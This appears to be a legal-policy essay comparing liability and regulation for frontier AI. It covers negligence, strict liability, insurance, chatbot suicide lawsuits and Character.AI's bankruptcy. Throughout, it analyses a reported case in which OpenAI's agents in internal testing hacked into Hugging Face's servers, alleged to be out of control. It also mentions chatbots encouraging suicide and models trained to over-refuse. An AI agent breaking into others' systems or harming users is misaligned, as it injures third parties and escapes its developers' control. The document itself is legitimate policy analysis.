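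Strict liability gives companies more reason to look for new precautions than negligence does, because courts applying negligence tend to ask only whether a company followed established practice. But even strict liability gives companies too little reason to do research that competitors can copy, as Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability*. Suppose a new safety technique would cost $60 million to invent and would save each of ten developers $50 million in expected damages. Together they would save $500 million, but no single developer would pay for it. Weil would use prizes and public subsidies to encourage such research.

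A developer's knowledge also helps only if its estimate of the risk is roughly right. Suppose the developer in the example wrongly believes that its yearly chance of an accident is 0.1%, and that monitoring would halve it. It then expects monitoring to save $5 million in damages, so it won't spend $30 million on it. Because each company acts on its own estimate, the threat of damages has the least effect on those that take the danger least seriously. This is a problem for Weil's argument that liability works well when experts disagree about AI risk, although he is right that a legislature can make companies liable without settling the disagreement. OpenAI's responders overlooked the significance of the warning sign in May 2026, and an agency that received incident reports from every developer might have noticed the pattern sooner. Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for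 risks, since whatever it finds may become evidence against it.

One advantage of liability is that it can cover conduct that regulators didn't anticipate. A law requiring approval before a model's public release would not have covered OpenAI's July test, which took place inside the company. Ramakrishnan points out that the ordinary duty of care already applies to internal deployment and to a failure to protect a model's weights from theft, whereas product liability may not apply if the developer hasn't sold or distributed anything. Legislators can write rules for internal use, but they have to foresee the need for them.

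A developer can't lose more than it owns, which is a reason to prefer regulation to liability for the largest harms. Another reason is that victims may not sue, at least where they can't tell which model harmed them or whether AI was involved at all.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when somebody sues, while an agency has to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones. But frontier AI has only a few companies to inspect, and according to Ramakrishnan, together they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. An agency with a budget of $200 million a year would cost 0.1% of $200 billion. The delays it imposed might cost far more, depending on what it required.

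Shavell concludes that governments are broadly right to leave typical accidents mainly to liability and to regulate activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into either group, since the same model could send a payment to the wrong supplier or help someone start an epidemic.

### Why the two usually work better together

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) also models mathematically what happens when a government uses both. Companies in the model differ in how much harm, *H*, an accident would do. Each company knows its own *H*, but the regulator knows only the range across the industry and has to set one standard for everyone. If the regulator relies on that standard alone, it chooses the level of care that suits a company of average risk, so safer companies spend too much on care and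 riskier ones too little.

Under liability, each company matches its care to its own risk, but it counts only the harm it expects to pay for. If victims sue with probability *q*, and the company's assets are worth *y*, it minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*H*, *y*)

where min(*H*, *y*) is whichever of the two is smaller. Whenever *q* is less than 1, or *y* is less than *H*, the company takes too little care. The developer in the earlier example stops buying the monitoring once it expects to pay, on average, less than $6 billion of the $10 billion.

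To see how the two tools combine, suppose two developers can each buy the monitoring for $30 million and then add the separate network for $40 million. An accident would cause $10 billion in harm at the lower-risk developer and $40 billion at the higher-risk one. Each starts with a 1% yearly chance of an accident and expects to pay for half of the harm it causes. The table shows the yearly cost to society, which is the cost of precautions plus the expected harm.

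| Policy | Lower-risk developer | Higher-risk developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No precautions, $100 million | No precautions, $400 million | $500 million |
| Liability alone | No precautions, $100 million | Monitoring and network, $170 million | $270 million |
| Regulation alone | Monitoring and network, $95 million | Monitoring and network, $170 million | $265 million |
| Liability, plus a rule requiring monitoring | Monitoring, $80 million | Monitoring and network, $170 million | $250 million |

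With liability alone, the lower-risk developer expects monitoring to save it only $25 million, so it buys neither monitoring nor the network. A regulator acting alone has to require the network of both developers because the higher-risk one badly needs it, even though it wastes the other's money. When liability backs up the rule, the regulator can require only monitoring, and fear of damages leads the higher-risk developer to add the network. Shavell proves more generally that if liability remains a strong enough deterrent, the best regulatory standard is lower than it would be without liability, and using both tools works better than using either alone.

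But the combination isn't always better. If both developers expected to pay for only 30% of the harm, the higher-risk one would stop at monitoring, so the regulator would have to require the network and liability would add nothing. If they expected to pay for all of the harm, each would buy exactly the right precautions and the rule would be unnecessary.

Premise 2 therefore makes regulation unnecessary only when developers expect to pay for roughly all the harm they cause. If a catastrophe would cost many times what the developer is worth, preventing it probably depends mostly on regulation.

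The model leaves out that safety rules also make it easier for victims to win in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a breach of such a rule as strong evidence of negligence. Following the rule usually doesn't protect a company from being found negligent, so the company still has a reason to do more than the rule requires.

### When liability deters too much

Liability can also make companies too cautious. Suppose mistaken verdicts and inflated awards made the developer pay $20 billion on average for a $10 billion accident. The developer would then be willing to spend up to $100 million a year on a precaution that prevented only $50 million of expected harm.

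In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball says he thinks American courts made a mistake by expanding strict product liability in the mid-20th century. He blames the expansion for driving vaccine makers out of the US market and leading doctors to order unnecessary tests. Medical malpractice insurance rates rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s. Ball's main example is a groundskeeper who developed cancer after an accident with the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, later reduced to $21 million on appeal, although the US Environmental Protection Agency rated the chemical an unlikely cause of cancer. Ball compares the system to a casino, in which most people with legitimate claims get nothing and a few win large sums.

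This history gives good reason to worry about the costs of strict liability, but little information about its benefits. Ball acknowledges that the evidence is mixed and that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved, so his verdict that the whole change was a failure is hard to accept.

Kevin Frazier's objection is more about timing. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), he argues that nobody yet agrees on what phrases like "reasonable protections" require of an AI developer, and that judges without technical expertise could steer the technology in ways they don't intend. More than 1,000 AI bills were then pending in the US, mostly in state legislatures, and he expected small developers to struggle with the legal work. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) likewise expects special liability rules for AI to favor well-funded organizations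 over start-ups and nonprofits. Even a developer that wins in court has to pay for its defense, and a $5 million defense that OpenAI could easily afford would put a start-up with $3 million in the bank out of business.

Ramakrishnan raises what seems to me the most serious objection, which is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models.

The earlier project, which earns its developer $60 million a year, might also give other people $40 million a year in benefits that the developer can't charge for. Society would then gain $100 million a year and lose $80 million, so the project would be worth having. Under strict liability, the developer would still lose $20 million a year and drop it.

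The same problem can affect individual answers. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse too often. Many patients would then go without useful information, with very little loss to the developer.

### Weil's reply

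Weil agrees with Frazier that reasonable care is hard to define for AI, but thinks this favors strict liability, which doesn't require a court to define it. Under strict liability, a developer also doesn't need a different compliance program for each state, because it has the same incentive everywhere to make its system safe enough to justify the damages it might have to pay.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill along these lines, for cases such as when a model told to make money hacks into bank accounts. The developer would have to pay if the victims showed that the model's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The victims would not have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Frazier objects that this could make even a very careful developer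 liable, but Weil considers that the purpose of the bill.

Strict liability deals well with uncertainty about fault. It does less to answer Ball, whose Roundup example depended on whether the weedkiller had caused the cancer, because a jury would still have to decide that. The start-up would also still have to pay its legal bills.

Weil argues that if AI is as valuable as Frazier believes, companies will still invest heavily in it even if they must pay for the harm they cause. When outsiders share in the benefits, Weil proposes that governments reward developers with grants, tax credits or prizes, while still making them pay for harm. In the example, a $40 million grant would turn the developer's $20 million loss into a $20 million profit, so the project would go ahead.

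Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant wouldn't change how the model answers the question about medicine. The developer would receive the money however the model answered, and each helpful answer would still expose it to a lawsuit. To fix this, a government would have to subsidize particular answers in particular circumstances, which seems impractical. For everyday uses, Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument, because a court applying negligence can decide that giving the answer was reasonable.

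The worry that liability will deter too much is much less convincing for catastrophic risks, and Ball doesn't rely on it there. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he writes that liability alone "only weakly incentivizes" companies to guard against such risks, because managers tend to ignore losses that extreme. He would prefer to handle most other harms through contracts between developers and their customers, in exchange for protection from lawsuits. His possible compromises include a central regulator, perhaps like the Food and Drug Administration, and industry best practices that would shield any company that followed them.

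Developers could therefore worry too much about lawsuits over medical advice and too little about causing an epidemic. Making all liability stricter would reduce the second problem but worsen the first. A legislature could instead apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but someone would have to decide which capabilities qualify. Ramakrishnan doubts there is a clear line between a model that can attack a power grid by itself and one that is merely good at finding flaws in code. Wherever legislators drew the line, they would be judging how dangerous a model is before it had hurt anyone, which is much of what a regulator would have to do.

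## Proving who is at fault and what caused the harm

The threat of damages motivates developers to prevent accidents only if victims can win their cases. In the earlier example, monitoring costs the developer $30 million a year and saves it $50 million in expected damages if every accident leads to a judgment for the full amount. If only half of them do, the saving falls to $25 million and the developer doesn't buy the monitoring.

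A victim can be likely to prove each point and still win too rarely to deter developers. Suppose the victim must prove whose model did the damage, that its developer was careless, that the carelessness caused the loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind. If the victim has an independent 85% chance of proving each point, they win 52% of the time. Monitoring then saves the developer $26 million, which is still less than it costs. If the victim didn't have to prove carelessness, the chance of winning would rise to 61%, monitoring would save nearly $31 million, and the developer would buy it. The percentages are only illustrative, but they show why scholars of AI liability argue so much about who has to prove what.

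### What a victim has to prove

Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies as a result. The family sues the model's developer for negligence.

The family has to show what a reasonably careful developer would have done and that this developer did less. Jurors know roughly how a careful driver behaves, but frontier AI has few settled practices to compare against. The developer also holds most of the evidence. Weil adds in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that even developers can't verify whether a model is aligned.

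Ramakrishnan thinks people exaggerate the problem of opaque models. Courts judge a car's design by looking at the manufacturer's policies, its decisions and the car's fatality rate. They also find drivers careless without knowing what went on in their brains. A jury can judge a developer's testing and monitoring the same way, although it will probably need an expert to explain them. Independent experts may be hard to find, because many used to work for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models.

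To prove causation, the family must show that the model shut down the hospital's computers and that the developer's carelessness caused it to do so. If the developer skipped a month of safety tests, the family has to show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back.

The harm must also be foreseeable. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident "unprecedented" but predicted that such incidents would become more common. An English-law commentary on Mondaq asks whether the first incident was therefore unforeseeable, while later ones should be expected. If so, the first victim of a new kind of AI failure might lose a case that a later victim would win.

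If a criminal told the agent to attack the hospital, the developer can blame the criminal. American courts have ruled both ways on this kind of defense, as two of Ramakrishnan's examples show. In 2008, Florida's highest court held that anyone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. In 1998, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against the maker of fertilizer that someone turned into a weapon, because the fertilizer was as safe as a farmer would expect. Whether a frontier model is more like the anthrax or the fertilizer may depend on whether it is helping to design a pathogen or to write ordinary code.

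Courts are already facing the question of who is at fault when users misuse AI. In St. Clair v. X.AI, a woman alleges that users had xAI's chatbot alter photographs to show her in sexually explicit images. She sued only the company, not the users, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

Finally, some losses fall outside negligence law even when everyone agrees who was careless. The law mainly protects bodies and property, and it usually gives no remedy for purely financial loss or emotional distress unless the parties had a special relationship. If a badly tested AI agent cheats someone out of their savings, that person may therefore have no claim against its developer. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole" and wants courts to recognize a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that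 do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. There is some precedent in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let the victim of an investment banker's fraud sue the bank for poor supervision, although the loss was purely financial.

### Three alternatives to negligence

*Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities* makes the developer's carefulness irrelevant, but a court must first decide that the activity qualifies. The traditional test comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, and has six factors:

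1. how likely the activity is to harm others
2. how serious the harm is likely to be
3. whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
4. how uncommon the activity is
5. whether it is unsuitable for the place where people carry it on
6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Weil's case depends mostly on the third factor, because he thinks a large risk remains even when a frontier developer is careful. The fifth factor matters less for software than for dynamite, since a model can do damage far from where it runs. The sixth could be argued at length, because it depends on the value of AI.

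A newer version of the Restatement keeps two conditions: the activity must create a highly significant risk despite reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Weil considers the second condition clearly met for now, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make that condition harder to meet.

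A bigger obstacle is that courts have generally applied this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Gun sellers escape it because the danger comes from improper use. The doctrine therefore seems to fit a developer that tests a dangerous model on its own computers better than one that sells access to it, even though selling access makes misuse much more likely.

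*Products liability* requires a product, a commercial sale or distribution, and a defect. It can favor victims: in California, once a victim shows that a product's design was a substantial factor in the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But the sale or distribution requirement excludes models that are stolen, used internally, or lent to an outside tester, and probably those published without a commercial motive. A model with no defect can also do harm because the developer's employees failed to notice that a customer was misusing it. Ramakrishnan points out that this is careless conduct by the company, which no change to the model's design would have prevented.

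*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. AI systems are not employees or legal persons, so at present developers are not vicariously liable for what they do. Several scholars would change this. Weil illustrates the limits of such a change with the example of a nightclub. The club is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Likewise, a developer might have to pay when a model used unlawful means to finish its assigned task, but not when it pursued a goal of its own acquired in training. Vicarious liability would then not cover the loss-of-control cases that worry safety researchers most.

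Courts would also have to decide when a model has been negligent. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer gave it a bad database. The model's answer may have been reasonable given that database, even though the developer was careless. Courts also can't simply compare a medical model with ordinary doctors, because once nearly all doctors use the same model, its error rate will match theirs and it will never count as negligent. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should examine the developer's conduct, not the model's.

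### Weil and Ramakrishnan on fault

Weil favors strict liability partly because victims don't have to prove fault. Ramakrishnan agrees that some victims need help, but would provide it through a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" within negligence law. A victim who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts might define a malfunction as conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or as conduct that violates a clear expectation of safety.

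Ramakrishnan would let juries infer that someone was careless when a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide. This would be a fairly small change, because juries can already draw the same inference about some accidents under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). For example, when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, a jury can infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, because barrels don't normally fall out of windows otherwise.

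The doctrine could have much of the same effect as strict liability. In the example with four points to prove, it would restore the developer's reason to buy monitoring if it raised the victim's chance of proving carelessness from 85% to 98%. Whether it would raise the chance that far depends on how easily a developer could persuade juries that it had been careful.

Weil's second argument is about causation. Even a victim who proves that a developer tested too little may be unable to show that more testing would have prevented the injury. Strict liability avoids this problem, because the victim only has to connect the model to the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the rules of proof when a defendant was clearly careless. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain decided not to try to rescue a crewman who had fallen overboard and been missing for more than five hours. Nobody could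 show that a rescue attempt would have saved him, but a federal appeals court ordered full damages.

That is a good answer for a victim already in court, but it's less convincing about deterrence, because a developer deciding whether to buy monitoring can't know whether a future judge will be lenient. Weil's rule is more predictable. Ramakrishnan suggests, while admitting this is speculation, that judges under strict liability might demand stronger proof of causation, because they would no longer hear the evidence of carelessness that makes them lenient.

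Ramakrishnan's other objections to strict liability concern its side effects. One is that the public could lose benefits such as useful medical answers if developers have to pay for every harm. Another involves developers too small to pay for a catastrophe. Suppose such a developer can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the company, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release might convince a jury that the company had been careful, which would save it from bankruptcy. The logic is sound, but it depends on executives believing that a jury would find the company not liable after a trillion-dollar disaster.

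Negligence suits also expose what companies knew, because victims' lawyers look for ignored warnings and rushed tests. Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that reputational damage deters companies more than the money they lose in court. Strict liability gives lawyers less reason to look for such failures, although they would still want evidence of recklessness to claim punitive damages.

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most sharply about a developer that took every precaution a reasonable company would take and still caused harm. Weil would hold it liable, while Ramakrishnan would let a jury excuse it unless going ahead despite the remaining risk was itself unreasonable. In most other cases, the malfunction doctrine seems likely to make outcomes under negligence fairly similar to those under strict liability.

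### The Hugging Face incident as a legal case

Weil notes that OpenAI would be liable under ordinary employment principles if one of its employees had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. No employee did, and each available rule presents some difficulty.

| Rule | What Hugging Face would have to establish | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI was careless, and this caused a loss that the law compensates | Much of the loss may be purely financial |
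| Strict liability | Testing a model's hacking ability is abnormally dangerous | A court would have to add a new activity to a short list |
| Products liability | OpenAI sold or distributed a defective product | OpenAI was using the models internally |
| Vicarious liability | The models committed a wrong in the course of their work | AI systems have no legal duties to breach |
| Federal hacking law | Someone "intentionally" accessed the computers without permission | No employee intended the break-in |

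English law has a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a "person" who gains unauthorized access, and the Mondaq commentary concludes that the Act probably doesn't cover an AI agent acting without human intent.

In July, Weil thought that fault would be hard to prove. Hugging Face's best argument was that OpenAI had relaxed its models' safeguards, but doing so might have been a reasonable way to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's precautions did not look obviously careless to him. He took the incident as evidence for strict liability, because a serious risk had remained despite those precautions.

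The negligence case looks much stronger now that OpenAI has published its timeline. After weeks of warning signs, its staff took a compromised internal service offline, then resumed testing only two days later. A jury could find the decision to resume careless without understanding how the models work. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, urge investigators to focus on such management decisions. They warn that talk of "rogue" agents helps the company by making an ordinary failure of safeguards look like an unforeseeable event. The timeline supports both their argument and Ramakrishnan's claim that courts can judge a developer without examining the model's internals.

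Under a 2025 California law that Ramakrishnan cites, defendants can't escape civil liability with the crudest form of the "rogue agent" defense, which is to argue that an AI system acted autonomously, but victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

The kind of loss could be the hardest part of a claim by Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters someone's database and destroys nothing, but leaves the owner with heavy bills for investigating the intrusions and securing the database. Tort law currently offers no redress for that. Hugging Face suffered more, since the agents ran code on its servers and copied data, but cleanup is probably a large part of the cost. A court might have to recognize the new duty Ramakrishnan proposes before it could award the full amount.

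In other respects, Hugging Face is about as well placed to recover damages as any victim of an AI hack will be. OpenAI identified itself, publicly described its decisions, and can afford to pay. Without that disclosure, Hugging Face might not have known whom to sue. According to Weil, its investigators had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without identifying the model behind them.

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants an order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and make the company change its development practices. OpenAI told ABC News that the suit is "completely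 without merit" (*AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This is the only lawsuit known to have followed from the break-in, and Hugging Face has not joined it.

LASST is suing under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Its central allegation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, is that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the incident. This injury is much less direct than Hugging Face's, so the court could dismiss the case without deciding what OpenAI owes to the companies its agents hack.

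Public authorities may learn more than private plaintiffs, because many of them can demand documents before anyone files suit. Nguyen and colleagues report that by November 3, inquiries had been opened by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida acting individually.

### What the chatbot cases show

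Most of the evidence on how courts treat AI developers comes from a different kind of harm. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead. The judge rejected the company's argument that the chatbot was a service rather than a product, and declined to hold that its output was protected speech, according to the National Law Review. The parties settled in January 2026, as did those in four related cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

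The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. As Ramakrishnan recounts, their complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, and it blamed Raine's death on a mental illness it said he already had. A San Francisco court is now handling this and similar cases together.

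Courts still disagree about whether software is a product. In 2023 a California trial court held that social media platforms are not products, but it let the negligence claims against them continue. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product.

These cases moderately support premise 3. Judges have not treated AI as too mysterious for the courts, and the Raine complaint shows that lawyers can make detailed allegations about a developer's decisions even before a trial. But chatbot cases are unusually easy to trace. The family knows which company's chatbot the victim used, a transcript may record every word, and the injury is a death, which negligence law clearly covers. Even so, OpenAI disputes that its chatbot caused the harm.

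The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic would probably have no transcript. They might never have used the model, and the person who did would have good reason to hide it. Garcia's success in arguing that a chatbot is a product would also be little help if the harm came from internal testing or stolen weights.

### Many small causes and published weights

Proof is even harder when AI adds to a harm that was already common. Suppose criminals commit 10,000 frauds in a year, of which 9,000 would have happened without AI. Each victim can show only a 10% chance that AI was responsible. Civil courts normally require more than 50%, so every victim loses and developers pay for none of the 1,000 extra frauds. If AI had caused 6,000 of the 10,000, each victim could show a 60% chance, and developers might have to pay for all 10,000, including the 4,000 that AI did not cause.

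American courts have sometimes found ways around such problems. In 1980 California's highest court heard a case about DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women and that later harmed their daughters. Many daughters couldn't find out which company had made the pills their mothers took, so the court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. Judges also relaxed the rules of proof for people who got cancer from asbestos.

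The DES solution fits AI badly. The daughters knew the drug had injured them and only needed to identify its maker, whereas the fraud victims don't know whether AI was involved. The pills were also nearly identical, while AI models differ greatly in what they can do and which requests they block. Dividing damages by market share would make a developer with strong safeguards pay as much as an equally large one with none.

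Published weights make it harder to identify the model involved. A developer can keep records of what customers ask for when they use a model on its servers, but it has no such records if a criminal downloads the weights and runs the model at home. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards the riskier form of release.

For example, suppose a model kept on the developer's servers has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that causes $1 billion in harm, and victims could trace the attack to the model 80% of the time. The developer's expected damages are $8 million. If publishing the weights would triple the chance of an attack to 3% but cut the chance of tracing it to 10%, the developer's expected damages would fall by $5 million, to $3 million.

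Ramakrishnan thinks negligence handles this better than strict liability, because a jury could find publication itself careless. But a jury can do that only if the victims have identified the model the attacker used. In the example, even if the developer were certain to lose every traceable case, it would pay only $3 million, so the choice between the two rules matters much less than the missing records.

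It can also be unclear who is responsible for changes made to a model after its weights are published. If someone downloads a model, removes its safeguards and republishes it, the original developer may have taken every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan doubts that victims should always be able to recover damages from the developer then, since this might make open release too expensive for anyone. Vicarious liability wouldn't apply to the developer either, because a model that someone else runs is no longer acting on the developer's behalf.

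### Proposals to make proof easier

Legislators have responded with several bills, most of which would change what a victim has to prove about fault.

| Proposal | What would make a company liable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Lack of reasonable safeguards against hacking, or running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | Senators had introduced it by October 1, 2026 |
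| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | A defective design, a failure to warn or a broken express warranty | Introduced in September 2025; still a proposal in Ramakrishnan's 2026 article |
| New Jersey A5607 | An injury to a user from using a chatbot | Before the Assembly Appropriations Committee; neither house has passed it |
| Rhode Island and New York bills | Conduct by an AI system that would be a tort if a human did it | Introduced, as of Weil's July 2026 article |

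The AI Agent Accountability Act deals most directly with events like July's. According to MeriTalk, it would require safeguards from any developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and failure to build them could bring criminal as well as civil liability. This would remove the problem of intent. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might be able to hack, since it was testing them for that ability. But a court would still have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, which is the hardest question in negligence law.

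The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue under familiar product liability standards. Barnes & Thornburg explains that individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could bring cases, and that companies that deploy AI systems could be liable for misusing them. The Act would settle whether AI counts as a product, but rules designed for products are a poor fit for a model that is kept inside the laboratory.

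New Jersey's bill goes further on fault by making a chatbot provider liable for a user's injury even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. The National Law Review notes that the bill doesn't make clear whether the user must prove a defect. The bill could also cover an ordinary business that puts a customer service chatbot on its website. But its duty of safety protects only users, so it would give no claim to Hugging Face or to a patient whose hospital an AI agent had shut down.

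The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, and a New York bill based on the same principle, would help such outsiders most, because they would make the developer pay unless a user or another company was at fault. Under either bill, Hugging Face would have a strong claim over the July break-in, because a human who broke into its servers would plainly have acted wrongfully and no outside customer was involved.

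The European Union has already changed its law through a Product Liability Directive adopted in 2024. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, a product was defective if it lacked "the safety which a person is entitled to expect." The new directive keeps a similar test but makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They also presume a defect when an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage, which is close to what Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

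The directive has gaps too. Only individuals can claim, and it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, so it wouldn't help a company in Hugging Face's position. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped businesses as well as individuals by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, leaving such claims to each country's own rules on fault.

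None of these measures would have told Hugging Face whose agents were on its servers. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make developers pay extra damages if they fail to discover and disclose a harm and a court later holds them liable for it. That would give developers a reason to investigate, but a developer confident that nobody could trace the harm would still lose nothing by staying silent, unless the law already required it to report the incident.

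## Harms larger than a company can pay for

A victim who wins in court still can't collect more than the developer has. Lawyers call a defendant *judgment-proof* if it can't pay the damages a court could order. This affects safety as well as compensation, because once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the threat of damages gives it no further reason to care how much worse the accident could be.

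### Assets as a ceiling on deterrence

In Shavell's model, a company counts the harm it might cause only up to the value of its own assets. A company worth $2 billion therefore takes the same care whether an accident would cost $10 billion or $10 trillion.

In the earlier example, monitoring costs $30 million a year and halves the 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident. A developer worth $2 billion expects to pay $20 million a year in damages without monitoring and $10 million with it. The $10 million saving is less than the cost of monitoring, so the developer doesn't monitor.

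As before, the developer would buy the monitoring only if it stood to lose at least $6 billion. Suppose the law requires the developer, which has only $2 billion, to carry a $4 billion policy that starts paying once its own money has run out. If the insurer charged just enough to cover its expected losses, the premium would be $40 million a year without monitoring and $20 million with it. Monitoring would then save the developer $20 million in premiums and $10 million in its own expected damages, just enough to pay for it.

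This works only if the insurer lowers the premium when the developer takes care. If the premium is $40 million either way, monitoring again saves only $10 million and the developer skips it. Insurance can even make a company less careful. With no insurance, the developer would lose its whole $2 billion in a $3 billion accident. With $4 billion of cover that pays from the first dollar, at a fixed premium, it would lose nothing. Economists call this effect *moral hazard*. To limit it, Weil would have the insurance pay only after the company's own assets are gone, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

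Bankruptcy also slightly offsets this effect, because the company's creditors bear part of what it spent on care, money that would otherwise have gone to them. In the example, this is worth only 0.5% of $30 million, or $150,000 a year. Trout cites pollution studies that found strong evidence that companies took less care when bankruptcy limited their losses, and evidence from oil and gas drilling that compulsory insurance can help.

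### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A small case from 2026 shows what can happen to victims when an AI company runs out of money. Character Technologies, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy on October 12. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*. In court papers, the company estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, Mint reported.

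The settlements with Garcia and four other families were still preliminary and unpaid when the company filed for bankruptcy, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, which cites Reuters. The amounts are not public. Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits and leaves the plaintiffs to claim a share of whatever remains. The National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* explains that states can still seek court orders against harmful practices but may be unable to collect money.

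Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, nonexclusive license to the company's technology. It also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expects to pay them a total of $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve the releases from legal liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

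On December 2 the company announced that a new firm called Smirks and Pangs would buy the app and the rest of the business for $24.7 million in cash. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that a hearing on both sales was due the following Monday. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that state attorneys general who oppose the sales asked for a seven-day delay. As of December 5, the judge had not approved either sale. Together the sales would raise $44.7 million, less than the lowest estimate of the company's liabilities.

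Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the lawsuits did not destroy a healthy business. The proceeds of both sales would have kept it going for only about five months. The company blamed the cost of computing power and staff as well as legal expenses, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The threat of damages may still have had an effect. The company's banker approached 28 possible buyers, and the National Law Review reports that the lawsuits and investigations were a significant obstacle to a deal.

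The case does show that a company's valuation is a poor guide to what victims could collect. Much of an AI company's value lies in its employees, who can leave, and in expected profits that may never come. Disney expects to pay the staff $180 million, about four times what the two sales would raise, and creditors have no claim on that money. The families may also get money from Google, which was also a defendant and agreed to settle.

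### How much the largest developers could pay

Frontier developers are far richer than Character.AI. Trout asks whether they could survive a $20 billion judgment, choosing that figure because it is roughly the most insurance any company can buy commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each has net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Many of the start-ups probably could not have in 2025. For OpenAI and Anthropic, Trout thought survival depended on whether investors would provide more money after a disaster. Both have since made plans to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's offering could be the largest ever, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

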